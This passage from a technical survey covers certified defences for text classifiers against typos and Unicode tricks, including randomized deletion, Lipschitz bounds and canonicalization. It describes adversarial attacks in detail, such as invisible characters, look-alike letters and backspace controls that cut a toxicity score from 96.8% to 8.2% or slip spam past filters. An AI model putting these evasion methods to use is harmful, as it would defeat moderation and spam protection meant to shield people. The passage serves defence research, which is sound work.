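The experiments use five English datasets. Two are AG-News and the IMDB film reviews. SpamAssassin is a collection of emails, and LUN and SatNews serve to train detectors of unreliable and satirical news. The elements are words, meaning anything between two spaces, so all the radii count edited words. The table gives the deletion rate that Huang and colleagues highlight for each dataset:

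| Dataset | Average length (words) | Deletion rate | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median radius (words) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

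Accuracy falls only slightly except on IMDB, where a review's verdict may depend on a few words that most thinned copies lack. On AG-News, accuracy is still 91.7% at a deletion rate of 90%, even though the stories are so short that the base classifier receives only about four words in each copy.

Higher deletion rates, however, soon reduce accuracy on most datasets. At 99%, the radius can be at most 68 edits. Malware detection reached that limit with no further loss of accuracy, but the median radius was 25 words on SpamAssassin, 19 on LUN, 16 on SatNews and 6 on IMDB, and accuracy on those four fell to between 68% and 87%. On AG-News, accuracy was 25%, no better than guessing among four classes. About two thirds of the thinned copies of an average AG-News story are empty.

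To compare these certificates with those of the masking method, RanMASK, Huang and colleagues introduce certified cardinality, the number of different texts that a certificate covers. Comparing radii alone would be misleading, because RanMASK covers only substitutions, while CERT-ED also covers insertions and deletions and therefore many more texts at the same radius. On SatNews, the median radius was 7 words for RanMASK and 8 for CERT-ED, while the median certified cardinality was 10^47 for RanMASK and at least 10^54 for CERT-ED. CERT-ED had higher accuracy and higher certified cardinality on four of the five datasets. On AG-News, the results depended on the deletion rate.

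Certified cardinality is useful for such comparisons but is a poor measure of safety. Huang and colleagues assume a vocabulary of 50,265 words, so each further edit multiplies the number of texts by a million or more, and nearly all of them are nonsense that no attacker would send.

### Results under attack

Huang and colleagues also attacked the classifiers directly, with no limit tied to the certified radius. DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack described earlier, is the one that matters most for typos. The table gives accuracy under this attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset:

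| Dataset | No defence | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 43.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| IMDB | 30.0% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 80.2% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| LUN | 78.5% | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| SatNews | 61.4% | 80.8% | 81.8% |

CERT-ED also did better than RanMASK against two attacks that replace words with similar ones. Against two attacks that can insert words as well, it did worse than RanMASK on AG-News, IMDB and SpamAssassin, even though its guarantee covers insertions and RanMASK's does not. Under one of these attacks, Clare, RanMASK's accuracy on AG-News was 77.3% and CERT-ED's was 67.9%.

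Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to speed. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and CERT-ED answers queries faster, so Clare made an average of 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a test with equal numbers of queries. The time limit also distorts the SatNews results. Every Clare attack on the two smoothed classifiers there timed out and was counted as a failure, so the classifiers' high scores don't measure robustness.

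The AG-News row shows that a model with a small certified radius can still be vulnerable to larger attacks. The certificates typically cover two or three words, and an attacker who misspelled more than that lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 56.9%.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

A single deletion rate suits texts of average length. A long email could lose more words without becoming unrecognisable, and a higher rate would raise its ceiling. *AdaptDel*, by the same four researchers as *CERT-ED*, makes the rate depend on the number of words n:

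ψ(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

Above a certain length, each copy keeps about k words on average, however long the text is. For SpamAssassin, p_min is 90% and k is 23. An email of 230 words or fewer has a deletion rate of 90% and a ceiling of 6 edits, while one of 460 words has a rate of 95% and a ceiling of 13.

The earlier proof no longer applies, because an insertion or deletion changes the length and with it the rate. Two similar texts still share a common subsequence, but they thin it differently. The new proof looks for the base classifier that would lose the most votes. Suppose the common subsequence has two words, the rate is 0.5 for the received text x and 0.6 for the slightly longer x', and at least half of the copies from x are known to get class y:

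| Words kept | Probability from x | Probability from x' | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| First only | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Second only | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

The worst base classifier assigns y to copies that make up half the probability for x but as little as possible for x'. It therefore assigns y in order of increasing ratio, first to the copy with both words and then to one of the copies with a single word. The probability of y for x' is then 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, compared with 0.50 if the deletion rates were equal.

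This is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose items that reach a required total weight at the lowest total value. Such problems can be hard, but this one can be solved by sorting the copies by how many words they keep, because the ratio depends only on that number. The bound then depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their common subsequence. To certify a radius, the algorithm goes through the possible numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions instead of the possible texts. This takes less than 5% of the running time. For realistic texts, the rates differ far less than in the example. Adding five words to a 460-word email changes its rate from 95% to about 95.05%.

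A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length. For each group, it uses the training data to find the number of kept words that gives the largest radius while certified accuracy stays above a set level. This search runs once per dataset and takes 8 to 12 hours on one GPU. The table compares both versions with a fixed deletion rate of 90%. Yelp is a collection of reviews with one to five stars. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of 0.

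| Dataset | Fixed rate: accuracy | Mean radius | AdaptDel: accuracy | Mean radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6% | 0.75 | 57.0% | 0.99 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3% | 2.35 | 88.0% | 2.86 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8% | 5.03 | 97.7% | 6.25 | 96.9% | 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2% | 4.94 | 97.9% | 5.65 | 95.1% | 10.69 |

AdaptDel increases the mean radius by 14% to 32%, mostly on longer texts. AdaptDel+ more than doubles it on SpamAssassin and LUN but increases it only slightly on the review datasets. On Yelp, accuracy without smoothing is 69.3%. Every smoothed version is more than ten points less accurate there and certifies at most one edit for most reviews.

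The paper's headline result is that the median certified cardinality grows by up to 30 orders of magnitude. At six or seven orders per edit, this amounts to about five more words. The comparison is also with a fixed rate of 90%, and a higher fixed rate achieves most of the gain. *CERT-ED* gives results at 95% for the same datasets and base model:

| Method | SpamAssassin: accuracy | Median cardinality | LUN: accuracy | Median cardinality |
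|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, 90% | 97.8% | 10^38.7 | 98.2% | 10^37.7 |
| Fixed rate, 95% | 97.8% | 10^67.0 | 96.1% | 10^61.4 |
| AdaptDel, at least 95% | 97.7% | 10^69.8 | 96.2% | 10^65.7 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 10^72.7 | 95.1% | 10^66.9 |

On SpamAssassin, raising the fixed rate to 95% accounts for 28 of the 34 orders of magnitude, without reducing accuracy. Adapting the rate to length adds only about one more edit to the median. It probably helps more in a system that receives both very short and very long texts.

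AdaptDel and CERT-ED performed about equally well under attack. Both had an accuracy of 54.0% on IMDB under the DeepWordBug attack. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, started from a higher accuracy and did slightly better than both against the two attacks that insert words. But an attack that substitutes words reduced its accuracy to 6.0%, compared with 57.5% for AdaptDel.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies deletion smoothing outside classification, to research on how networks work inside. Researchers use a dataset to identify a circuit, the set of components responsible for some behaviour. The method repeats this search on thinned versions of the dataset, which lets it keep only the components whose place in the circuit provably survives a limited number of edits to the dataset, but it gives no guarantee about edits to a text.

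### Deleting characters instead of words

All the text experiments above delete whole words, so they don't directly measure robustness to character edits. A misspelling inside a word counts as one substituted word, so a radius of 6 covers typos in any six words, but typos that add or remove spaces need separate treatment. Huang and colleagues point out that the method can also certify character edits directly if it deletes characters instead of words. The proof would be the same, but they don't test this version, and no one seems to have published an experiment with it on ordinary text.

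The difficulty is easy to see from the ceiling. A radius of r requires a deletion rate of at least (½)^(1/r), even if the vote is unanimous. For a news story of 250 characters, this has the following consequences:

| Radius (characters) | Lowest possible deletion rate | Characters left | Chance that a given five-letter word survives whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 125 | 1 in 32 |
| 2 | 71% | 73 | 1 in 460 |
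| 3 | 79% | 52 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 5 | 87% | 32 | 1 in 27,500 |
| 10 | 93% | 17 | 1 in 740,000 |

At a deletion rate of 50%, "company wins grant to study peptides" might become "cpywis rato sd eps". At 80%, it might become "mi gtdp". A person might guess a word or two of the first and nothing of the second. Deleting characters damages nearly every word, whereas deleting whole words leaves the remaining few intact, and "grant" or "peptides" alone may be enough to identify a science story.

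The method could still work with unreadable copies, since malware files with 99.5% of their bytes missing would mean nothing to a person either. A network trained on thinned text could learn that "ppt" often comes from "peptides", and the vote combines evidence from 1,000 copies. But those malware files were hundreds of kilobytes long, while a news story at the same deletion rate would keep one character. A subword tokenizer would make the task even harder by cutting the fragments into pieces the model rarely saw in its earlier training, so a network that reads single characters would be a more natural base classifier.

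The outcome probably depends on the task. Identifying the language of a long document might work well, because letter frequencies survive random deletion. Sentiment classification would be among the hardest cases, because accuracy on IMDB reviews already drops five points when nine words in ten are deleted, and deleting characters often reduces "not" to "n" or "t". For short texts, a radius of one or two characters may be the largest that deletion can certify. Deterministic methods can also certify radii of that size for convolutional networks, in a single run instead of 5,000.

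## Lipschitz bounds: a certified edit distance from one forward pass

A single run of a classifier is enough for a certificate if the developer knows a limit on how much one edit can change the scores. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derive such a limit for character-level convolutional networks. Their method, LipsLev, is meant to cover insertions, deletions and substitutions of any character, and it uses no sampling.

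The limit is called a Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L · d. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is usually too hard, but a certificate needs only an upper bound on it.

### From a margin to a radius

Let y be the predicted class and z any other class. The margin m is the score of y minus the score of z. If one edit changes this margin by at most L, then r edits change it by at most rL, because an attacker can reach any text at distance r through r single edits. The prediction is therefore safe against z up to the radius

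r = ⌊ m / L ⌋

and the certified radius is the smallest such value over all the other classes. Take an invented margin of 3.0 and an L of 1.2. The ratio is 2.5, so the radius is 2. After two edits the margin is still at least 0.6, but after three it could be −0.6. (If the ratio is a whole number, the last edit could produce a tie, so the classifier must break ties in favour of y.)

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial mainly about images, compares two networks on the same photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 of the photograph. For a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the prediction provably could not change within a distance of about 0.24.

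Randomized deletion relies on a similar limit, since one edit can change a class's share of the votes by at most 1 − p, where p is the deletion rate. But a convolutional network computes its margin directly, so it has no vote shares to estimate.

### Measuring distance inside the network

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to bound each layer's constant separately and multiply the results. This requires a way to measure the distance between two possible inputs to the same layer. The first layer's inputs are strings, so Levenshtein distance works. Later layers receive sequences of vectors, and two vectors are rarely exactly equal. Levenshtein distance would count a change from 0.50 to 0.51 as a full edit, the same as a change from 0.50 to 50.

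Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead use the ERP distance, short for "edit distance with real penalty", which Lei Chen and Raymond Ng introduced in 2004 for comparing time series. It fills in the same kind of table as Levenshtein distance but charges each edit according to its size. For sequences of vectors a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, the rule is

E(i, j) = min { E(i−1, j) + ‖aᵢ‖, E(i, j−1) + ‖bⱼ‖, E(i−1, j−1) + ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖ }

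where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Deleting or inserting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the length of their difference. For example, the cheapest way from (2, 0.5, 3) to (2, 3.2) is to delete 0.5 and change 3 to 3.2, at a total cost of 0.7.

ERP distance equals Levenshtein distance when each character is a vector of zeros with a single 1 and a vector's length is its largest absolute entry. Every character then has length 1, and so does the difference between any two different characters, so each edit adds exactly 1 to the distance.

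### What one edit can do to the score

The networks in the experiments have one convolutional layer with filters of width q. They apply a ReLU to its outputs, add up the results over all positions, and multiply the sum by a set of weights for each class.

A substitution is the easiest edit to follow through these steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vectors of any two characters differ by at most 2, and that the filters cover three characters. Each of the three places in the filters has its own weight matrix. Let the most that these matrices can stretch a vector be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. As the filters slide along, the altered character appears once in each place:

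| Place of the altered character | Most the matrix can stretch a vector | Largest change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| First | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **3.0** |

The ReLU can't enlarge a difference. Adding up the outputs over the text gives a total change of at most 3.0, since no other filter position contains the altered character. If the final weights for y and z differ by a vector that can turn a change of 1 into at most 0.4, the margin changes by at most 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2. In general,

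L = c · (‖K₁‖ + ‖K₂‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · ‖w_y − w_z‖

where c is the largest cost of changing a character's vector, K₁ to K_q are the filter's matrices, and w_y and w_z are the final weights of the two classes. The length of the text does not appear in the formula.

The bound is usually loose because reaching it requires several worst cases at once. The attacker would have to swap the two characters with the most different vectors, each filter matrix would have to stretch that difference as much as possible, the ReLU would have to pass it on in full, and the changes would have to add up in exactly the direction that hurts y most. The slack multiplies across layers, so if each of three layers has a bound twice as high as necessary, the product is eight times too high and the radius shrinks accordingly.

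### Insertions and deletions

An insertion or deletion is harder to bound than a substitution because it also shifts all the letters on one side of it. LipsLev uses the ERP distance, which ignores the shift and counts only the size of the inserted or deleted character's vector. The same c covers this size, and LipsLev then applies the same filter and output factors as for a substitution.

With wide filters, the formula can allow too small a change. Suppose "a" is encoded as 1 and "b" as −1, and a filter seven characters wide subtracts the last number in its window from the first. In a long text that reads "ababab…", letters six places apart are always equal, so the filter outputs 0 everywhere. Inserting an "a" next to another "a" in the middle changes this, because the six windows with one end on each side of the join now have different letters at their two ends. Three of these windows give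 2 and three give −2, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the sum rises by 6. But c is 2 and the filter's two nonzero weights have size 1 each, so the formula allows a change of only 2 × 2 = 4.

The insertion separates letters that the filter used to compare, but the formula accounts only for the new letter. A safe constant would have to count every window that spans the edit, and would give smaller radii. This does not affect the derivation for substitutions. For the other edits, the exhaustive check on AG-News offers some reassurance at distance 1, since the share of stories it found robust was 23 percentage points higher than the share LipsLev certified, but those totals can't show that every certificate was correct.

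Numerical errors can also invalidate a certificate. The power method, the usual way to compute the most a matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, approaches the answer from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping it early underestimates L and therefore overstates the radius. They also cite a formal check of a Lipschitz certifier for images, which found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the certifier reported 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust, but attacks within the stated distance found errors on more than the remaining 1.58%.

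### Training with the constant built in

Ordinary training does nothing to keep L small. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small image classifiers with about 45% accuracy each. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 7,618.8 for the classifier with ordinary training and 15.2 for the one with limits on its weights, which also held up better under attack.

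Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to lower L by adding a penalty on it to the training loss, but this did not produce useful certificates. The likely reason is that the radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L. Doubling the final weights doubles both, which leaves the radius unchanged but lowers the classification loss on texts that the network already gets right. The classification loss therefore pushes the weights up while the penalty pushes them down, and much of the training changes the scale of the scores without changing the radius. If the penalty is too weak, L ends up large, and if it is too strong, the scores shrink towards zero.

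LipsLev instead divides each layer by its own constant throughout training. After this division, the character vectors, the filters and the final weights each have a constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. The certified radius is therefore just the margin, rounded down. Enlarging the weights no longer has any effect, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the margin per edit. Once training is over, the developer can do the division once and store the result, so it adds nothing to the running time.

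This constraint doesn't rule out any set of predictions. Dividing all of a trained network's scores by the same number doesn't change which class scores highest, so every network of this kind has an equivalent with a constant of 1. But the constraint does affect what the network learns in training. If scores can grow freely, the network can confidently separate two texts that differ only slightly, whereas with a fixed constant, a confident score requires evidence spread over many characters. The network may therefore not learn to correctly classify texts that differ from another class in only a few characters.

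Brau and colleagues describe several refinements from work on images. One subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that the class has to win by a margin. Another adjusts a "temperature" to favour larger radii over accuracy on clean inputs. Doubling the training set also added about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. These methods don't depend on the kind of distance, so they might improve LipsLev as well.

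### Accuracy and running time

LipsLev certified 38.80% of the AG-News stories at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2, so about half of the correct predictions had a margin of at least 1 and fewer than a fifth had a margin of at least 2. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under the Charmer attack grows from 23 points at distance 1 to 33 at distance 2 because the bound assumes that the second edit does as much damage as the worst possible first edit.

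These figures are well below the 87.1% robust accuracy that interval training achieved on the same dataset, but the attacker in that test could only replace letters with those on neighbouring keys, which allows far fewer versions of each story.

The loss of accuracy on clean text is a more serious drawback. On SST-2, the constrained networks classified 63% to 67% of unaltered sentences correctly, against 86% to 89% for unconstrained models. Always guessing the same class would be right about half the time, so the constrained networks lost more than half of the unconstrained models' advantage over guessing. Few developers would accept this loss for protection against one or two typos.

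Shorter sentences were harder to certify, and they were also less often robust in the exhaustive check. The formula fits this, because the margin can grow with the length of the text while L stays the same.

LipsLev's great advantage is speed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that it is four orders of magnitude faster than existing approaches. An exhaustive check of an AG-News story takes 15 to 29 seconds, so LipsLev would take a few milliseconds, and the same run also gives the certificate at distance 2.

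Interval bounds are much slower than this. They work only at Levenshtein distance 1, and even there the certifier must run the convolutional layer on every string one edit away. In a network with one such layer, the only step left after pooling is to multiply by the final weights. Doing this for each string would take little extra time and give the exact answer, so for these networks intervals are hardly faster than brute force, and they prove less.

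### Why transformers resist

LipsLev covers only convolutional networks, but most text classifiers in use today are transformers. Three parts of a transformer make it hard to extend the method to them. The first is the subword tokenizer, which can turn one typo into several changed tokens.

Position encodings are another obstacle. A convolutional filter applies the same operation everywhere in the text, so moving a letter one place along doesn't change how the filter processes it. Many transformers, however, add a vector to each piece of text to encode its position, so inserting one character at the start changes the vector at every later position. Suppose neighbouring position vectors differ by 0.1. Shifting 250 letters by one place then adds 25 to the ERP distance, while the inserted letter itself might add only 1. The distance added by one edit therefore grows with the length of the text.

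Self-attention is the hardest part to fix because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Take three positions that hold the numbers 0, t and −t, and let each number serve as its own query, key and value. The first position weights all three equally, so its output is their average, 0. If its number changes from 0 to a tiny ε, it gives more weight to t than to −t, and its output becomes about (2t² + 1)ε/3. The output moves about 67 times as far as the input when t = 10, and about 6,700 times as far when t = 100. This ratio grows without limit as t increases, so no single constant works for every t.

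The vectors that enter a real transformer come from a fixed vocabulary, so their size is limited, and Lipschitz bounds exist for inputs of limited size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews several, all of which grow with the size of the input. One contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of positions. For 250 positions this factor is 62,750, and it is then multiplied by the size of the vectors and the weights. A later bound is smaller by a factor of roughly √n, or about 16 here. A certificate for a transformer would have to multiply such bounds over all its layers. The bounds also compare only inputs with the same number of positions, so they don't cover insertions or deletions.

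Some researchers have changed the attention layer to give it a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues describe a version that compares queries and keys by their squared distance instead of their dot product, although its bound still gets worse as the text gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every transformer component that lacks a finite constant.

Newhouse and colleagues went further and limited the weights throughout training, in models of up to 145 million parameters. A very small model with a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted the next piece of Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. On internet text, a larger model with a constant below 10 was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a similar model without limits. To match the 39.4%, they had to let the upper bound on the constant rise to 10^264.

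The true Lipschitz constant of that last model may be far smaller than the proven bound. Its largest activation on a big batch of text was 160, against 148,480 in the ordinary model, and Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case. But a certificate has to divide the margin by the proven bound, and any realistic margin divided by 10^264 rounds down to a radius of zero. Their bound also applies to changes in vectors, so it would still need an equivalent of the ERP distance to cover typos.

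No one appears to have overcome all three obstacles. Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe LipsLev as a first step towards Lipschitz certificates for language. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, even for ordinary distances between vectors, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Model size doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since image networks without attention have reached a billion parameters with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For edit distance, recent work has used a different method. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues published certificates that build on randomized deletion, which needs no bound on attention.

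## Unicode canonicalization: an exact guarantee against look-alike and invisible characters

The certificates so far cover a few edits of any kind. Canonicalization, a much simpler method, covers any number of edits that don't change how a text looks. For example, a spammer who expects a filter to catch the word "free" can replace an "e" with a Cyrillic letter of the same shape, or put invisible characters between the letters. The word looks the same to a reader, but the filter receives a different string. Canonicalization undoes such changes before the classifier runs by replacing every string in an equivalence class with one fixed representative.

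### How different strings come to look the same

Unicode, the standard for text on computers, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" is U+0430. Fonts usually draw the two alike, but a text model receives the numbers. There are several ways to exploit this:

| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | Cyrillic "а" in place of Latin "a" |
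| Invisible character | A zero-width space (U+200B) in the middle of a word |
| Composed or decomposed accent | "é" as one code point, or as "e" followed by a combining accent |
| Direction control | "4321" after a right-to-left override (U+202E), which the screen shows as 1234 |
| Deletion control | An extra letter followed by a backspace (U+0008) |

Such edits can put a text very far from the original in Levenshtein distance. The title of *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,000 invisible characters, which put it 1,000 edits away from the title that readers see. If each letter in a 250-letter text has one look-alike, the text has 2^250 versions, or about 10^75. Invisible characters make the number infinite, because an attacker can always add another.

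### The proof

As with a robust encoding, the classifier is f(x) = g(c(x)), where c is a fixed function, here from strings to strings. If c(x') = c(x), then

f(x') = g(c(x')) = g(c(x)) = f(x).

The certificate holds no matter how many characters differ between x and x', and regardless of g's design or weights. It therefore applies unchanged to transformers, which Lipschitz bounds could not handle. It is deterministic and requires no extra runs of the model.

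The perturbation set B(x) is now the class of all strings that c maps to the same representative as x. If the prediction for x is correct, it is correct for the whole class. Certified accuracy and robust accuracy therefore both equal the classifier's ordinary accuracy. Choosing c involves the same trade-off between stability and fidelity as choosing a robust encoding.

### Why typos do not form classes

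If one string shares a representative with a second, and the second shares it with a third, then the first and third share it too. The same is true of rearranging a word's inner letters, but not of being one typo apart. For example, "spam" is one deletion from "pam", and "pam" is one substitution from "ham", but "spam" and "ham" are two edits apart.

If no single edit can change the output of c, then c must send every string to the same representative, and the classifier gives every text the same label. For example, "spam" and "pam" are one edit apart, and so are "pam" and "ham", so all three must share a representative. A chain of single edits connects any two strings, so all strings must share one. The connected components of Jones and colleagues avoid this only because they link vocabulary words alone and keep the first and last letters fixed.

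Looking alike isn't strictly transitive either, since small differences can add up to a visible one. But chains of look-alikes are short in practice, and most letters have no look-alike in their own alphabet, so merging along these chains joins far fewer unrelated words.

### Normalization forms

The mildest official procedure handles characters that Unicode can encode in more than one way. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings, such as the two encodings of "é", represent the same abstract characters and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers variants that may look different, such as a circled 1 and a plain 1, or the single-character ligature "ﬁ" and the two letters "fi".

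The algorithm first splits every composite character into its parts, repeating this if a part can itself be split. It then sorts the accents on each letter into a fixed order, so that a "q" with a dot above and a dot below has one encoding, whichever dot the writer typed first. Two of the four forms finish by joining letters and accents again where a composite character exists:

| Form | Splits by | Joins again | "é" becomes | "ﬁ" becomes |
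|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical equivalence | No | e + accent | unchanged |
| NFC | Canonical equivalence | Yes | é | unchanged |
| NFKD | Compatibility equivalence | No | e + accent | f + i |
| NFKC | Compatibility equivalence | Yes | é | f + i |

Two equivalent strings always have the same normalized form, which is the main design goal of normalization. Each normalization form can therefore serve as c, with the matching kind of equivalence as the perturbation set.

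This doesn't stop the spammer, however. Cyrillic "а" and Latin "a" are different abstract characters, so none of the four forms converts one to the other. The forms also don't remove zero-width spaces.

### The skeleton

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) goes further. It includes a table of confusable characters, which assigns each one a prototype made of one or more ordinary characters. The Cyrillic "с" has the prototype "c", and the ligature "œ" has "oe". The table supports a procedure called the skeleton, whose core has four steps:

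1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove all "default ignorable" code points, a class that includes zero-width characters and direction controls.
3. Replace each character with its prototype.
4. Convert to NFD again, because the prototypes may contain accents in the wrong order.

Take the word "café", with a Cyrillic "а", a zero-width space after it, and "é" as a single code point:

| Step | Code points | Number |
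|---|---|---|
| As received | c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, é | 5 |
| NFD | c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, e, accent | 6 |
| Remove ignorables | c, Cyrillic а, f, e, accent | 5 |
| Prototypes | c, Latin a, f, e, accent | 5 |
| NFD again | c, Latin a, f, e, accent | 5 |

An ordinary "café" ends up as the same five code points, so a classifier that receives skeletons can't distinguish the two.

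The candidate pairs for the table came from volunteers and from programs that searched fonts for identical shapes. The Consortium dropped pairs that always looked distinct at common sizes, then merged pairs that had a character in common. One line, for example, links a Coptic letter to "c" through a Greek one. The Consortium accepts that this makes the test "overly inclusive" in places. The Turkish dotless "ı", for instance, shares a prototype with "i" because the two look the same under an accent, although they differ without one.

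For text that may run in both directions, the full skeleton first puts the characters in the order a screen would show them and mirrors characters such as brackets where the screen would. The four steps then follow.

### Order and repetition

Applying several normalization forms in sequence gives the same result as applying a single form. That form uses compatibility equivalence if any form in the sequence does, and it joins characters if the last one does. For example, NFC followed by NFKD is the same as NFKD alone.

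Other steps give different results in a different order:

| Received text | One order | Result | Reverse order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "account", override, "4321" | Resolve direction, then remove controls | account 1234 | Remove controls, then resolve direction | account 4321 |
| "paypaI" with a capital i at the end | Skeleton, then lowercase | paypal | Lowercase, then skeleton | paypai |
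| "ſend" with an old-fashioned long s | NFKC, then skeleton | send | Skeleton, then NFKC | fend |

In the first row, removing the control character too early leaves an account number that the reader never saw. The standard offers a shortcut that skips the reordering if a left-to-right text contains no letters from right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew or Arabic. The shortcut would produce the same error here, because the override reverses digits even when the text has no such letters. It is safe only for texts that contain no direction controls.

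Boucher and colleagues trace a real use of the trick in the second row, a fake "paypaI.com", to July 2000. To catch this trick, a project described in paultendo's blog post *confusable detection without nfkc* computes the skeleton before converting to lowercase. In the third row, NFKC maps the long s to "s", but the confusables table maps it to "f" because of its shape.

The one-line proof holds for any of these orders, since each is a fixed function. The order changes the set of strings the guarantee covers, and a developer wants this set to match what readers see.

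Applying a normalization form a second time changes nothing. The same is true of the four-step core of the skeleton, although errors in the tables before version 7.0 broke this rule in some cases. A second run of the full skeleton can change the text, because the first run puts a Hebrew word into left-to-right display order and the second reverses the letters again.

The proof holds even if a second run of canonicalization would change the text again, as long as training texts and incoming texts go through the same number of runs. Inconsistent runs have caused security failures elsewhere. One service turned the username "BIGBIRD", typed in small raised capitals, into ordinary capitals on the first run and into "bigbird" on the second. An attacker could register the raised version, request a password reset and take over the "bigbird" account.

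A program should canonicalize a text before splitting it into chunks. If it cuts the text between "e" and its accent and normalizes the two parts separately, even NFC can't combine them into "é", but a text that already has the composite "é" keeps it whole.

Software doesn't always follow the current standard. The skeleton function in *confusable detection.rs*, a file from a library for the Rust programming language, applies NFD, replaces characters with their prototypes, and applies NFD again. It doesn't remove ignorable characters, so the zero-width space in "café" would remain.

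### The attacks of 2021

Boucher and colleagues showed that models did badly without canonicalization. They tested five open models and three commercial services on translation, toxicity detection, textual entailment, name recognition and emotion classification. The attacker could see a model's outputs but not its weights, and made up to five invisible changes per text. The attacker chose these changes with a genetic algorithm, which kept and recombined the most damaging candidates.

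The toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2% after the attacker added letters followed by backspaces. With five changes, attackers got the particular wrong answer they wanted in up to 80.0% of cases for entailment, 90.2% for name recognition and 79.2% for emotion. For entailment, the model already gave the target answer in about a third of cases before any change. Google Translate rendered "paypal" as "PayPal" in Russian, but returned the Russian word for "father" when the input contained one Cyrillic letter.

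Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier or on the models for names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers may have discarded these characters. If so, these systems already contained a small canonicalization step, and the proof above explains why the attack had no effect.

They proposed a defence for each kind of change: remove invisible characters, map look-alikes to their common counterparts, put the text into display order, and carry out the deletions. They also tested a single defence against all four kinds, in which software draws the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition. On the translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, direction controls or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the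 recognition software made mistakes.

This defence is also a canonicalization. If two strings produce exactly the same image, the recognition software returns the same text for both, even if that text is inaccurate. The guarantee does not hold for look-alikes whose images differ by even a few pixels, which is consistent with the results.

### Spam filters and language models since then

Five years later, look-alikes still defeat systems in use. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained a BERT spam filter and also tested three phone apps. They first checked that the altered messages survived delivery between real phones. Look-alikes and invisible characters arrived intact, but direction controls did not. The table gives the share of spam messages that each filter caught:

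| Filter | Unaltered | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.0% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| Mezo | 89.6% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

The BERT filter caught 94% to 97% of messages with typos in their spam keywords. Robustness to typos is therefore weak evidence of robustness to look-alikes.

Salman and colleagues tried adversarial training as a defence. Training on every kind of attack raised the BERT filter's score on look-alikes to 99.5%, but training only on inserted letters and invisible characters raised it to 79.7%. A system that combined this second model with two others, and flagged a message if any of the three classified it as spam, scored 88.6%. It also flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.30% for the original BERT filter.

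The skeleton would probably have done better with almost no downside. Salman and colleagues generated their look-alikes using code from Boucher and colleagues, who took their look-alikes from the Unicode Consortium's lists. The confusables table should therefore undo nearly every replacement in the test, and a filter trained on skeletons would give the same answer for the altered message as for the original.

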